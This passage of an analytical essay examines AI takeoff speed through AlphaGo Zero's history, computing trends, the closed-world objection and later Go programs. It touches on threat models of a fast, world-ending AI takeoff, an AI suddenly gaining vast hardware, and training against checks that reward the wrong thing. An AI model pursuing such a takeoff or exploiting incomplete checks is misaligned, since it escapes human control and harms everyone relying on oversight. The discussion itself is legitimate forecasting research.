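Yudkowsky was willing to predict that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it. He also thought GPT-3 lacked something that more layers would not supply, and that a big architectural innovation would be needed. Christiano thought more layers, and perhaps a change in what the model is trained to optimise, would be enough.

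Christiano was closer to right about design, since most leading models are still Transformers. But developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning, which changes what the model learns to do. This fits the new training objective he allowed for, though someone on Yudkowsky's side could call it the missing innovation.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Progress became about 90 percent faster after April 2024 and has been fairly steady since, at around 15 points a year. Christiano's view allows for progress to speed up like this without a sudden jump.

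Scores on individual tests look very different. QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026) reported that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent fourteen months later, on a corrected set of problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5 percent around the test's release in March 2026, 30.2 percent in July, and 62.7 percent in September with its standard set-up.

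Much of this contrast can come from measuring progress in percentages. If a program's Elo rises steadily by 100 points a month against a fixed opponent, its win rate goes from 9 to 91 percent in eight months. The ARC-AGI-3 scores behave somewhat like this. If we treat them as chances of winning, the odds roughly tripled each month from March to July and then rose somewhat more slowly, so the 32-point gain after July does not mean that progress sped up. But a smooth curve can easily fit three points, and the scores are not really probabilities. Yudkowsky's complaint about handicap stones applies here too, because someone who tries enough scales will usually find one on which progress looks steady.

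The index has the opposite weakness. It averages many tests, so a sudden gain in one ability moves it only a little. Yudkowsky made the same objection to world output, which he thought was smooth because it adds up many small things. A steady index also would not rule out the dangerous change he described to Karnofsky, which might look like a 20 percent improvement on paper but make some essential step work for the first time.

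Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree on one forecast. In early 2022, Christiano published their estimates of the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. His was less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky's was at least 16 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, and work on AI for mathematics had become well funded by then.

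Christiano defines a slow takeoff in terms of economic growth, and the economic evidence for his view is weaker. World output is growing nowhere near 19 percent a year, the rate at which it would double in four years. If superhuman AI arrived soon, there might be no time for such a doubling first, and one commenter recalled Christiano saying that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

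*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI could produce a fast takeoff by itself. Suppose an economy's output is 100, of which AI produces 1. If AI's output quadruples every year and the rest stays constant, total output over the next four years is 103, 115, 163 and 355. Output more than doubles in the final year but had not doubled over any earlier four-year period, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

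## The closed-world objection: which features of Go the method relied on

Christiano attributed the jump in Go to how little anyone had invested in it. Other critics thought the game itself mattered more. Go is a closed domain, meaning its rules and goal are complete and known before anyone plays. A computer can therefore generate as much experience of Go as its owner will pay for. In an open world, a learner has to discover how things work by trying things and waiting for the results.

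In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), several researchers doubted that AlphaZero's methods would work far beyond games. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing". Chelsea Finn, who was using AI to control robot arms at Berkeley, said that all the recent results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulations of a robot arm include basic physics but miss details of how surfaces touch, so a robot that has to screw on a bottle cap needs practice with real bottles. Noam Brown, who was building poker programs at Carnegie Mellon, said that most strategic situations in real life involve hidden information.

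Silver and colleagues at DeepMind partly agreed, writing that their approach was "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". In such games, one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides see everything. They added that very similar algorithms had worked in video games, robotics, industrial control and online recommendations.

The objection bears on takeoff speed because AlphaGo Zero learned quickly partly by generating all its training data on DeepMind's own computers. Data on how glue dries, patients recover or customers buy arrives only as fast as those things happen. A system that depended on such data would have to wait for it however fast it could think, so AlphaGo Zero's three days of training would be a poor guide to how long that system would take to learn.

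Go was just as closed for earlier programs as it was for AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues note that NeuroGo and RLGO also learned by self-play but only reached the level of weak amateurs. So the closed domain can't explain why the breakthrough came when it did, though it does explain why nothing outside the computers slowed progress once DeepMind had a good enough method.

### Was AlphaGo Zero a blank slate?

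The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, attacked DeepMind's claim that its programs started as blank slates. He wrote the abilities of any mind or machine as

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where $a$ stands for its built-in algorithms, $r$ for its built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for its built-in knowledge and $e$ for its experience. A true blank slate would have $r$ and $k$ at zero and $a$ close to zero, and would get everything else from $e$.

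AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied the rules, the layout and symmetries of the board, and the tree search. They also chose convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters everywhere on the board, so the network can recognise a pattern learned in one corner when it appears in another. They knew the subject well, as the team included Fan Hui, the European champion, and ten members of the group behind the first AlphaGo paper.

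Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. That program was not given the rules and used no tree search. He guessed that DeepMind had tried it on Go and kept quiet about its failure, but he offered no evidence. His main point doesn't depend on that guess. If the Atari program could not have mastered Go, then AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to what people had built into it.

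He concluded that the method might well be enough for two-player games with no chance, no hidden information and a fixed set of moves, but that confidence should fall as a task becomes less like those games. He also complained that the conclusions of the *Nature* paper gave no such limits. The remark about zero-sum games does give one, but it is in the methods section, where fewer readers would see it.

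Marcus expected each kind of task to need its own built-in machinery, such as tree search for board games, operations on sentence structure for language, and geometry for three-dimensional scenes. If he was right, every new field would need a good deal of design work, much as Hanson thought. Language has since turned out to be a counterexample, because language models learned grammar with the Transformer, which has no sentence structure built in.

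He also noted that a person can play Go on a board of a different size without starting again, while DeepMind's program might need complete retraining. This turned out to be a limit of DeepMind's design. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the architecture of KataGo, a later open-source Go program, could train on both 9 × 9 and 19 × 19 boards, and that what it learned on the small board about who was winning carried over well to the large one.

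The rules are harder to dismiss, because few fields outside games have any that are short and complete enough to build in.

### Where the algorithm uses each feature

**Exact rules** make the search valid. To choose one move, AlphaGo Zero follows 1,600 lines of play, and the rules determine exactly which position comes after each move. A learned model that predicted the next position correctly 99 percent of the time would still have the correct position in 82 percent of cases after 20 moves, but in only 37 percent after 100. Some errors would be harmless, but the search would explore many positions that could never arise. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that a perfect model and a learned estimate are very different, especially when reality is complex.

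The search also has to return to the position it started from after every line it tries. This is easy in a computer, but a robot that has dropped a glass cannot go back and try holding it differently. Go also involves no chance, so each move leads to one position. In backgammon, a pair of dice can fall in 21 distinct ways, so a search would have to average over 21 outcomes after every move.

Go gives both players **full information**, so AlphaGo Zero's network needs only the stones, the recent history and whose turn it is to estimate who will win. In Texas Hold'em poker, a player who has seen only her own two cards faces 1,225 possible hands for her opponent. The value of her bet also depends on how she would have bet with other cards, because an opponent who knows that she bets only on strong hands will fold. No estimate based on the visible cards alone can capture that. Yet Brown's program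 Libratus, which finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals in January 2017, also learned by playing against itself. Hidden information is therefore more of an obstacle to AlphaGo Zero's kind of search than to self-play in general.

**An exact final score** trains the value output and is the only training target that doesn't come from the program's own estimates. Most jobs have no such score. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a self-driving car, which should deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life in uncertain situations. An exact score can also measure the wrong thing. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. Domingos said that racist insults turned out to be the best way to do this, and Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day.

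**Equal opponents** keep the results informative. If a program wins with probability $p$, the average information in one result, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The result of an even game gives one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no result can give. A game that one side wins 99 times in 100 gives about 0.08 bits, and one that it wins 999 times in 1,000 gives about 0.01. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every time and learn almost nothing from the results. In self-play, the opponent starts exactly as strong as the learner and improves along with it. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that whatever you discover, your opponent immediately uses against you. Few problems outside games automatically get harder as the learner improves. Teachers can match exercises to their students' ability, but somebody has to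 design those exercises.

Go also helps because **unfinished positions contain clues about the result**. Jang and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, contrasted this with hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that a tiny change alters the whole output. Finding an input that produces a given output is a closed problem with exact rules, full information, an instant check and attempts that take almost no computation. But a nearly correct input looks no better than a hopeless one, so there is nothing for a network to learn. In Go, a network can learn to judge who is ahead long before the end. Jang compared this to weather forecasting, where nobody can predict every gust but forecasters can say roughly where a hurricane will go.

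### One correction per move, or one verdict per attempt

The exact rules also let AlphaGo Zero learn much more from each game, because its search can correct every move, whoever wins. Language models usually get far less from reinforcement learning. A model writes a long answer or works through a programming task, a checker decides whether the result is right, and training uses that single verdict to make everything the model wrote more or less likely. Patel put the length of such an attempt at more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

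Jang used Go to show why this is inefficient. In the example, two equally strong programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 because it happened to try one better move in a single game. If training simply encourages the winner's moves, only one of the 30,000 moves is useful to learn from, and nothing indicates which. A 51–49 result is also weak evidence of improvement. Luck alone typically moves a score by about five games in 100, and it takes around 10,000 games to tell a 51 percent player from an equal one with reasonable confidence. With search, nearly all of the 30,000 positions could provide a correction.

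Patel made a similar comparison for language. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has to finish the sentence "The sky is". If it is given the answer, "blue", it receives about 16.6 bits of information. If it can only guess and learn whether it was right, it receives on average about 0.0002 bits per guess and will need about 100,000 guesses to find the answer. AlphaGo Zero's training target is even more informative than a single right answer, because it shows how the search divided its visits among all the moves.

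The comparison exaggerates the problem for real language models, because developers train them on human text first and use rewards later, when the model already succeeds some of the time. Jang did not claim that whole-attempt training fails. With millions of attempts the useful moves stand out, and researchers reduce the noise by comparing each result with what they expected. But Patel pointed out that the problem gets worse as tasks get longer. If an agent has to do two days' worth of work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, it uses a lot of computing to produce each result.

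Language models could in principle use AlphaGo Zero's search. Jang mentioned that Google researchers had tried tree structures for reasoning, but he thought it was unclear whether these would ever work. Go has at most 362 moves in a position, so the search can visit the promising ones repeatedly, and the selection rule depends on counting those visits. In language, a system is unlikely to sample the same multi-word step twice, so the counts are of little use. In Go, the program can also stop a line of play after a few moves and estimate who is winning, whereas a half-finished argument is much harder to score. Jang expected search to suit mathematics better than business negotiations, because a mathematician can back up from a dead end and try another path.

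AlphaGo Zero's way of learning from each step doesn't carry over easily to text, even though a computer can handle text exactly, with no gap between practice and reality. This limit of the method has little to do with whether the world is open.

### What the same practice would cost elsewhere

AlphaGo Zero played its 4.9 million games in three days, about 19 every second. Playing them one after another at an hour each would have taken about 560 years. If each game had been a real-world trial lasting a day, 1,000 machines working in parallel would have needed more than 13 years. The 29 million games of the forty-day run would have taken the same machines 79 years.

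Adding machines shortens training only up to a point. AlphaGo Zero produced its games in batches of 25,000, each played by the best network so far, so the three-day run contained about 196 batches. If each game were instead a trial that took a day, 25,000 machines would need about 196 days to run those batches. If each trial took a year, as a test of a new crop or medical treatment might, the batches would take at least 196 years or so, however many machines were used. Engineers could use fewer, larger batches, but the program would then spend longer collecting data with an outdated network.

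These figures count only the games that AlphaGo Zero played, but most of its experience came from search. If an average game lasted 200 moves, with 1,600 simulations per move, the three-day run included about 1.6 trillion simulations. A program without a simulator could not realistically get that much experience from the real world. It would have to do without the search or, like MuZero, learn a model good enough to search in.

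However, learning does not always take as many trials as AlphaGo Zero used. A devoted human player might play 180,000 games in a lifetime, and 1,000 machines could collect that many one-day trials in six months. The delay depends on how many trials a system needs, how long each one takes and how many can run at once, and better learning methods reduce the number needed. The arithmetic is therefore strong evidence that AlphaGo Zero itself could not have learned a physical trade in three days, but weaker evidence that a later system that learns from much less would face the same delay.

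### Checking an answer without simulating the world

Go gave DeepMind a perfect simulator and easy verification, meaning a fast, automatic and reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded. The two are easy to confuse because the rules of Go provide both. The AI researcher Jason Wei focused on verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observing that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes many attempts to fill in but only a moment to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking whether it works is quick.

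The law in Wei's title holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. According to NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese blog post about Wei's essay, he gave five conditions for easy checking:

- there is an objective right and wrong;
- a check takes seconds;
- a computer can check many answers at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality;
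- the check ranks answers from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

The result of a Go game meets the first four but not the fifth, since AlphaGo Zero was told only whether it had won, not by how much. Its value output made up for this by learning to grade positions on a scale from a sure loss to a sure win.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, proposed a similar test in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. An AI can practise a task if the environment is "resettable" (the AI can start a new attempt), "efficient" (it can make many attempts) and "rewardable" (an automatic process can score each attempt). Go meets all three conditions, but so does writing code and running tests on it.

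The examples below show how the two conditions come apart.

| Task | Can a computer reproduce the task exactly? | Is there a quick, reliable check? |
|---|---|---|
| A game of Go | Yes | Yes, from the final position |
| A computer program with thorough tests | Mostly | Yes, as far as the tests go |
| A factual essay | Yes, it is only text | No, checking every fact can take longer than writing it |
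| A robot screwing on a bottle cap | Only roughly | Yes, a camera can see whether the cap is on |
| A new medical treatment | No | No, a trial can take years |

This narrows the closed-world objection. Programming and much of mathematics have no opponent and no board, yet an AI can practise them as fast as its hardware allows. People can also add tasks to this group by doing a little work beforehand to make them easy to check, as NOTA6 describes. For example, they can work out the answers to contest problems or write tests for code.

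A check, however, covers only what its writer thought of. Clicking around a website shows that it loads and that the buttons work, but not whether it is secure or will survive a million visitors. An AI trained against such a check would not be rewarded for getting security or capacity right. Protein folding is a middle case. Since 2008, hundreds of thousands of people have played Foldit, an online game that scores them on how stable and feasible their folded proteins are. Chemists know the rules roughly, so the score is a good guide, but a high score is still a prediction about a real molecule.

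Quick, inexpensive checks also provide less feedback than AlphaGo Zero had. A test suite checks the finished program but doesn't suggest a better choice for each line. Progress in a field like programming should therefore be faster than in medicine, but slower than it was in Go, with more resources needed for each attempt.

### Yudkowsky's answer and his challenge

Yudkowsky anticipated the closed-world objection in 2017, replying that people took centuries to learn even a closed game. They had all the facts they needed as soon as they knew the rules, so their progress must have been limited by how quickly and how well they could think, not by a shortage of facts. The same limit may account for much of the time people have spent on open problems.

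He then challenged Hanson's side to write down what the objection assumes. He said it assumes that the world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that can get through centuries of human-style learning in three days. It also assumes that people gathered those facts over centuries of shared culture, and that AI can't absorb them quickly from people, although people learn them from one another. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thought the world would end if it turned out to be false, and he wanted everyone to watch for evidence against it.

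François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher then at Google, warned against reading too much into these results, telling Quanta Magazine that "humans are not very good at games." If people are unusually bad at Go compared with walking, talking or handling objects, then the gap between centuries of human play and three days of training overstates how far AI would outpace people at other tasks.

Yudkowsky's challenge is still useful, because the answer could be a number. Suppose that people spend a fraction $w$ of the time in some field waiting for the world, and the rest thinking. If AI makes the thinking $s$ times faster and changes nothing else, work that took time $T$ now takes

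$$T' = T\left(w + \frac{1-w}{s}\right)$$

In Go, the share of time spent waiting, $w$, is practically zero, so faster thinking shrinks all of $T$. If $w$ is a tenth, even infinitely fast thinking cuts a century of progress only to ten years, and if $w$ is a half, only to fifty. The objection is therefore very strong in fields where people spend most of their time waiting, and weak where they mostly think. Neither side offered estimates of $w$ in 2017.

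Better thinking could also reduce the waiting. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain germ and each test takes a month. A laboratory that tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. If it numbers the chemicals in binary, it can mix them into ten pools, one for each digit, containing the chemicals with a 1 in that digit. The pools that kill the germ then give the binary number of the right chemical, so the laboratory needs only ten tests and can run them all in the same month. This works only if the chemicals don't interfere with one another. It also works in a dish but not in patients, because nobody could give a patient 500 untested drugs at once.

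The last part of the assumption has held up worst since 2017. Language models have absorbed a large share of what people have written down, in training runs that last months. This training doesn't give an AI the facts that nobody has written down, such as how a bottle cap feels when it catches the thread, or those that nobody has discovered yet. The closed-world objection still holds for these facts, and how much gathering them slows an AI depends on how many it needs and how long each one takes to get.

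## How sudden the gain was: trend, time and compute

Much of the argument about AlphaGo Zero's speed rests on its three days of training. The gain looks less sudden, or the jump appears in a different place, when we compare the gain with the work that led to it, the earlier trend, people's forecasts and the computing used.

### Three days of training, nineteen months of work

The day before AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, Miles Brundage put the team behind the first AlphaGo at 15 to 20 people in his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. He also reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told a conference that the company intended to try training AlphaGo entirely through self-play. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero at least 19 months after Hassabis described this plan.

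The versions in between approached that goal in steps. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from fast games AlphaGo had played against itself. The team repeated this process several times, and they call it "an initial step towards the tabula rasa algorithm". AlphaGo Master then used the new network and training loop but still started from human games, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

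The training was also quick because DeepMind ran many machines at once. At about 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, finishing in three days would have required about 1,500 machines, each playing one game at a time. No human player can speed up practice this way, so the short calendar time is an advantage for AI. But a developer can go faster only while it can get more chips.

The length of time that matters for takeoff depends on who does the design work. As long as people do it, both the 19 months and the three days of training matter. If AI systems could do it much faster, the training runs might become the main delay.

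### The trend before AlphaGo

Before AlphaGo, people usually tracked Go programs by their rank on KGS, an online Go server where strong players hold dan ranks and a higher number means a stronger player. Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that programs had been gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo did it in two years, so it clearly broke the trend on that measure.

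Other measures of the trend make the break look smaller. Brundage cited Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go within four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed, and Brundage thought Yamashita would probably have pushed his date back if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. Progress sped up again shortly before the Lee match. Facebook's program, darkforest, climbed two or three dan in a few months to a solid 5 dan, with only one or two people working on it. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. So neural networks were already improving other Go programs before most people had heard of AlphaGo.

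AlphaGo also ran on much more hardware than its rivals. Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, had an Elo rating of about 1,900 on DeepMind's chart, against 3,144 for the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. But AlphaGo's strength depended heavily on its hardware. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor (GPU), it rated about 2,200, only about 300 points above Crazy Stone. The largest version, with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, rated well over 3,000. Brundage couldn't find an earlier program that used more than about 36 processors, though the largest version of Facebook's program had 64 GPUs. He suggested keeping separate records for small projects and for large, well-equipped ones, because comparing the two mixes the effects of better methods and bigger budgets.

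Even so, hardware may leave much of the gap unexplained, because Crazy Stone might have gained much less from 280 GPUs than AlphaGo did. A method that turns extra hardware into strength is also an advance in itself. Brundage wanted someone to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster to find out how much they would gain.

The ratings of DeepMind's own versions show how little AlphaGo Zero added to the pace.

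| Version | Date of match or announcement | Elo | Gain | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | | |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 36 |

The last figure is too low, because DeepMind must have finished training before it announced the result. If training ended about three months after Master's online games, AlphaGo Zero kept up the earlier pace of a little over 110 points a month. So the main break in the trend came with the first AlphaGo, and AlphaGo Zero at most continued at that pace.

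### What people expected

Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol. A commenter on his 2021 conversation with Christiano found that the forecast on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was 65 percent the day before the match and had hardly moved since early February. The forecast on Metaculus, a similar site, was 64 percent. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters, whereas anyone can forecast on those sites, and he linked to a comment by one superforecaster. He was also surprised that his memory could be so wrong, since he had bet his own money on the match.

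The bigger surprise probably came earlier. DeepMind beat Fan Hui in October 2015 but did not announce the result until January 2016. One commenter reckoned that Metaculus forecasts then rose from about 20 percent to about 90 percent, which would preserve Yudkowsky's point with a different date. Another objected that the question covered only 2016. Someone could have expected a program to beat the best humans fairly soon but doubted that it would happen that year.

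Experts disagreed as well. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* that it would take about ten more years. But in early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a nearly perfect program for one form of poker, told Brundage it would take five years at most. Around the same time, experts at a game-AI gathering generally agreed that a serious effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Brundage knew of no proper survey, so the common claim that experts thought Go was a decade away is based on a few people's remarks.

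Brundage also made a rough forecast from DeepMind's figures for how AlphaGo's strength grew with the number of GPUs. He extended the trend to about five minutes of thinking per move, which gave a rating near 3,500, close to Lee's level, before counting any improvement in the program itself. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance against Lee. The forecast assumed that extra hardware would keep helping as much at higher levels, which he acknowledged might be false.

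These records support Christiano's view that people could predict the result of the Lee match, at least once they knew about the Fan Hui result. For the period before the Fan Hui result, they favour Yudkowsky, since a forecaster also had to guess that a large company was about to put a strong team on the problem.

Before AlphaGo Zero, Brundage wrote that if self-play alone could reach comparable strength, people should raise their estimate of how general and scalable AI methods were. AlphaGo Zero met that condition. Brundage also distinguished general methods for building narrow systems from general methods for building general systems. He thought most progress so far had been of the first kind, and AlphaGo Zero did not change that.

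### A jump in computing

According to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models trained with more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP), over ten times as many as any earlier model. The next model on a similar scale, Google's Meena, did not appear until 2020. OpenAI's first two GPT models were smaller, and GPT-3 came out later in 2020.

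Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* grades its estimates by confidence, and the true value may differ by a factor of 3, 10 or 30 depending on the grade. A threefold error would still leave AlphaGo Zero well ahead of everything before it, but a tenfold error might not.

Eric Jang's figures also show a large increase, from about 40,000 chip-hours for AlphaGo Lee to 464,000 for AlphaGo Zero, nearly 12 times as many, though the two programs may have used different kinds of chip. His figure for AlphaGo Zero seems to cover only the three-day run, since the 1,500 machines estimated above, with four TPUs each, would have used 432,000 chip-hours in that time. The 40-day run had about six times as many games and a network twice as deep, so it probably needed around 12 times as much computing as the three-day run.

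Higher spending therefore explains part of the jump in Go. If the price of computing halves every two years and everyone else's budget stays the same, a project that spends ten times as much gets the computing that the others could afford about $2\log_2 10 \approx 6.6$ years later. A project that spends a hundred times as much is about 13 years ahead. Christiano's estimate that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the trend lies between the two. With this assumed halving time, a large budget can produce a leap of that size on a graph even if the method stays the same.

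Spending explains only part of the gain. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee while playing on four TPUs to AlphaGo Lee's 48, and DeepMind compared four networks and found large gains from design alone. DeepMind had both a better method and far more computing power, and the method used that power well.

This supports Christiano's expectation that sudden leaps will be rarer where spending is already high. No company can easily spend ten times as much as its rivals on today's leading AI models, because those rivals already spend many billions of dollars.

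But the same evidence also suggests that a method discovered late could produce a sudden gain, because more computing power would be available by then. Brundage noted that more hardware had been enough to take AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He suggested that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms, hardware might have taken it from amateur to superhuman in one leap. This resembles one of the routes Yudkowsky listed in 2008, in which an AI suddenly gets access to thousands of times more hardware. Large AI companies are now building enormous data centres, so a much more efficient method could have a great deal of computing power available as soon as somebody finds it.

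### Catching up with fewer chips

Facebook was one of the first to repeat DeepMind's result, with a program called ELF OpenGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that its training used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. The project also clarified AlphaZero's training process and settings, which made the method easier to copy.

David Wu, then at the trading firm Jane Street, wrote KataGo, which became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on at most 28 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. It won 60 to 64 percent of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo. By Wu's rough measure of the computation used, KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo and at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, a project that spread its training over many people's computers for several years.

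| Program | Training hardware | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | thousands of TPUs | about 53 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs for self-play | 41 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 74 |
| KataGo, 19-day run | up to 28 GPUs | 1.4 |
| AutoGo (preliminary) | a small group of GPUs | about 0.3 |
| QZero | 7 GPUs | about 2.9 |

A chip-year is a different amount of compute on different chips, so only the large gaps matter. Wu's figure for AlphaZero may be too low. It equals 5,000 TPUs running for three days, but DeepMind's 2018 paper gives 13 days for the full Go run, which would be 178 TPU-years if all the chips worked throughout.

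KataGo played 4.2 million games, nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, so it saved compute mainly by using less per game. It started with a small network, which by Wu's measure took about a twenty-fourth as much compute to run as the final one, and moved to larger networks as training went on. It also searched fewer positions per move, averaging 225 to 400 compared with 1,600 for ELF OpenGo. The value output gets only one result per game, so it learns best from many games, while the policy output learns best from deep searches. KataGo therefore examined 600 to 1,000 positions on a quarter of its moves and 100 to 200 on the rest.

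Wu tested several changes by leaving each one out of a two-day training run and measuring how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Change | How it helps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing deep and quick searches | more games for the same computing | 1.37× |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then discounting the wasted visits in training | finds good surprises without teaching bad moves | 1.25× |
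| Letting some layers combine information from the whole board | a fight in one corner can depend on another | 1.60× |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | more feedback from each position | 1.30× |
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point | shows which area the network misjudged | 1.65× |
| Hand-made Go features, such as ladders, and small rule optimisations | less to learn from scratch | 1.55× |

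Together these changes make training about nine times as fast. Wu suspected the true figure was higher, because some changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering.

This is close to the pattern Hanson expects. No single change made training even twice as fast, but the gains multiplied. KataGo also brought back some of the Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had dropped. Wu wrote that AlphaZero succeeds without game-specific features but is "far from obsoleting them". Removing human knowledge made DeepMind's program simpler and more general, but using a little of that knowledge still reduced the compute needed for learning. Most of Wu's changes were not specific to Go, however, and he thought they might work in other areas of reinforcement learning.

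In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said there was so much room for improvement because DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaZero plain to show how well the basic method worked. This left many easy improvements, he said, and a lot of new ideas worked where most would normally have failed.

Reaching ELF OpenGo's level took little compute, but going far beyond it took much more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times the compute of the 19-day run.

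### Rebuilding AlphaGo in 2026

Jang's own program, AutoGo, reduced the cost further. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that work that once took a DeepMind research team and millions of dollars now takes "a few thousand dollars of rented compute", and he credited language models that write code. The computing company Prime Intellect gave the project a $10,000 grant. Jang's preliminary figure for AutoGo is about 3,000 GPU-hours, less than a hundredth of his figure for AlphaGo Zero.

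Jang reports in *AutoGo* that his best model wins 77 percent of its games against a recent KataGo release, a lead of about 210 Elo points. That result comes from 104 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 85 percent. AutoGo also isn't a clean repeat of AlphaGo Zero, because Jang's comparison of computing costs lists AlphaGo Zero and KataGo as having learned tabula rasa (from nothing), but not AutoGo. Its low cost is good evidence that a strong Go program is now cheap to make, but weaker evidence that learning Go from nothing costs that little.

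QZero did start from nothing, and it used no search at all in training. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained it for five months on seven GPUs at NetEase, a Chinese games company. Its network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for every move $a$ in a position $s$. After each move, training pulls that estimate towards

$$r - V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and $V(s')$ is how good the new position $s'$ looks for the opponent. The program learns from what it expects one move later, so results spread back from the end of the game. Its calculation of $V(s')$ also includes a term that rewards keeping several moves in play, so that it goes on exploring.

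These estimates are random at first, so the program would be learning from noise. Three attempts failed this way, with the network giving the same output for every move. Liu and Wang then made three new attempts, training the network first on the results of finished games, and all three worked.

QZero does not search during self-play, so each move needs only one network evaluation. It therefore used one GPU to play games and six to learn from them, whereas AlphaZero used 5,000 chips for playing and 64 for learning.

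Liu and Wang say that QZero's performance is comparable to AlphaGo's, by which they mean AlphaGo without search. On an online Go site, QZero settled at 5 dan, which they estimate as an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. AlphaGo without search rated about 2,200, and AlphaGo Zero rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Top professionals are around 3,600 to 3,800. QZero learned with little compute and was still improving steadily when they tested it, but it plays like a strong amateur and has not matched AlphaGo Zero. It is some evidence that a program can learn Go without looking ahead, although it still needed an exact simulator to play its games.

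### How long the lead lasted

Yudkowsky offered two possible reasons nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero in 2017: Google's TPUs and DeepMind's skill with existing ideas. Neither kept rivals out for long. Facebook built ELF OpenGo with GPUs, and Wu built another program with fewer than 30 of them. By 2019, anyone could download a superhuman Go program. Hanson's expectation of a modest, short-lived advantage fits this history well.

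Nobody knows exactly when other programs overtook DeepMind's, because DeepMind did not release its own for others to play against. KataGo could beat ELF OpenGo, but Jang said he wasn't certain whether KataGo was stronger than AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero.

DeepMind's lead in Go was also easy to lose. DeepMind published its method, which was simple, and Epoch AI's list of the largest models contains no game-playing program after AlphaGo Zero. Rivals were trying to match a program that was no longer improving. A company with a valuable general AI would have reasons to keep its methods secret and continue improving them.

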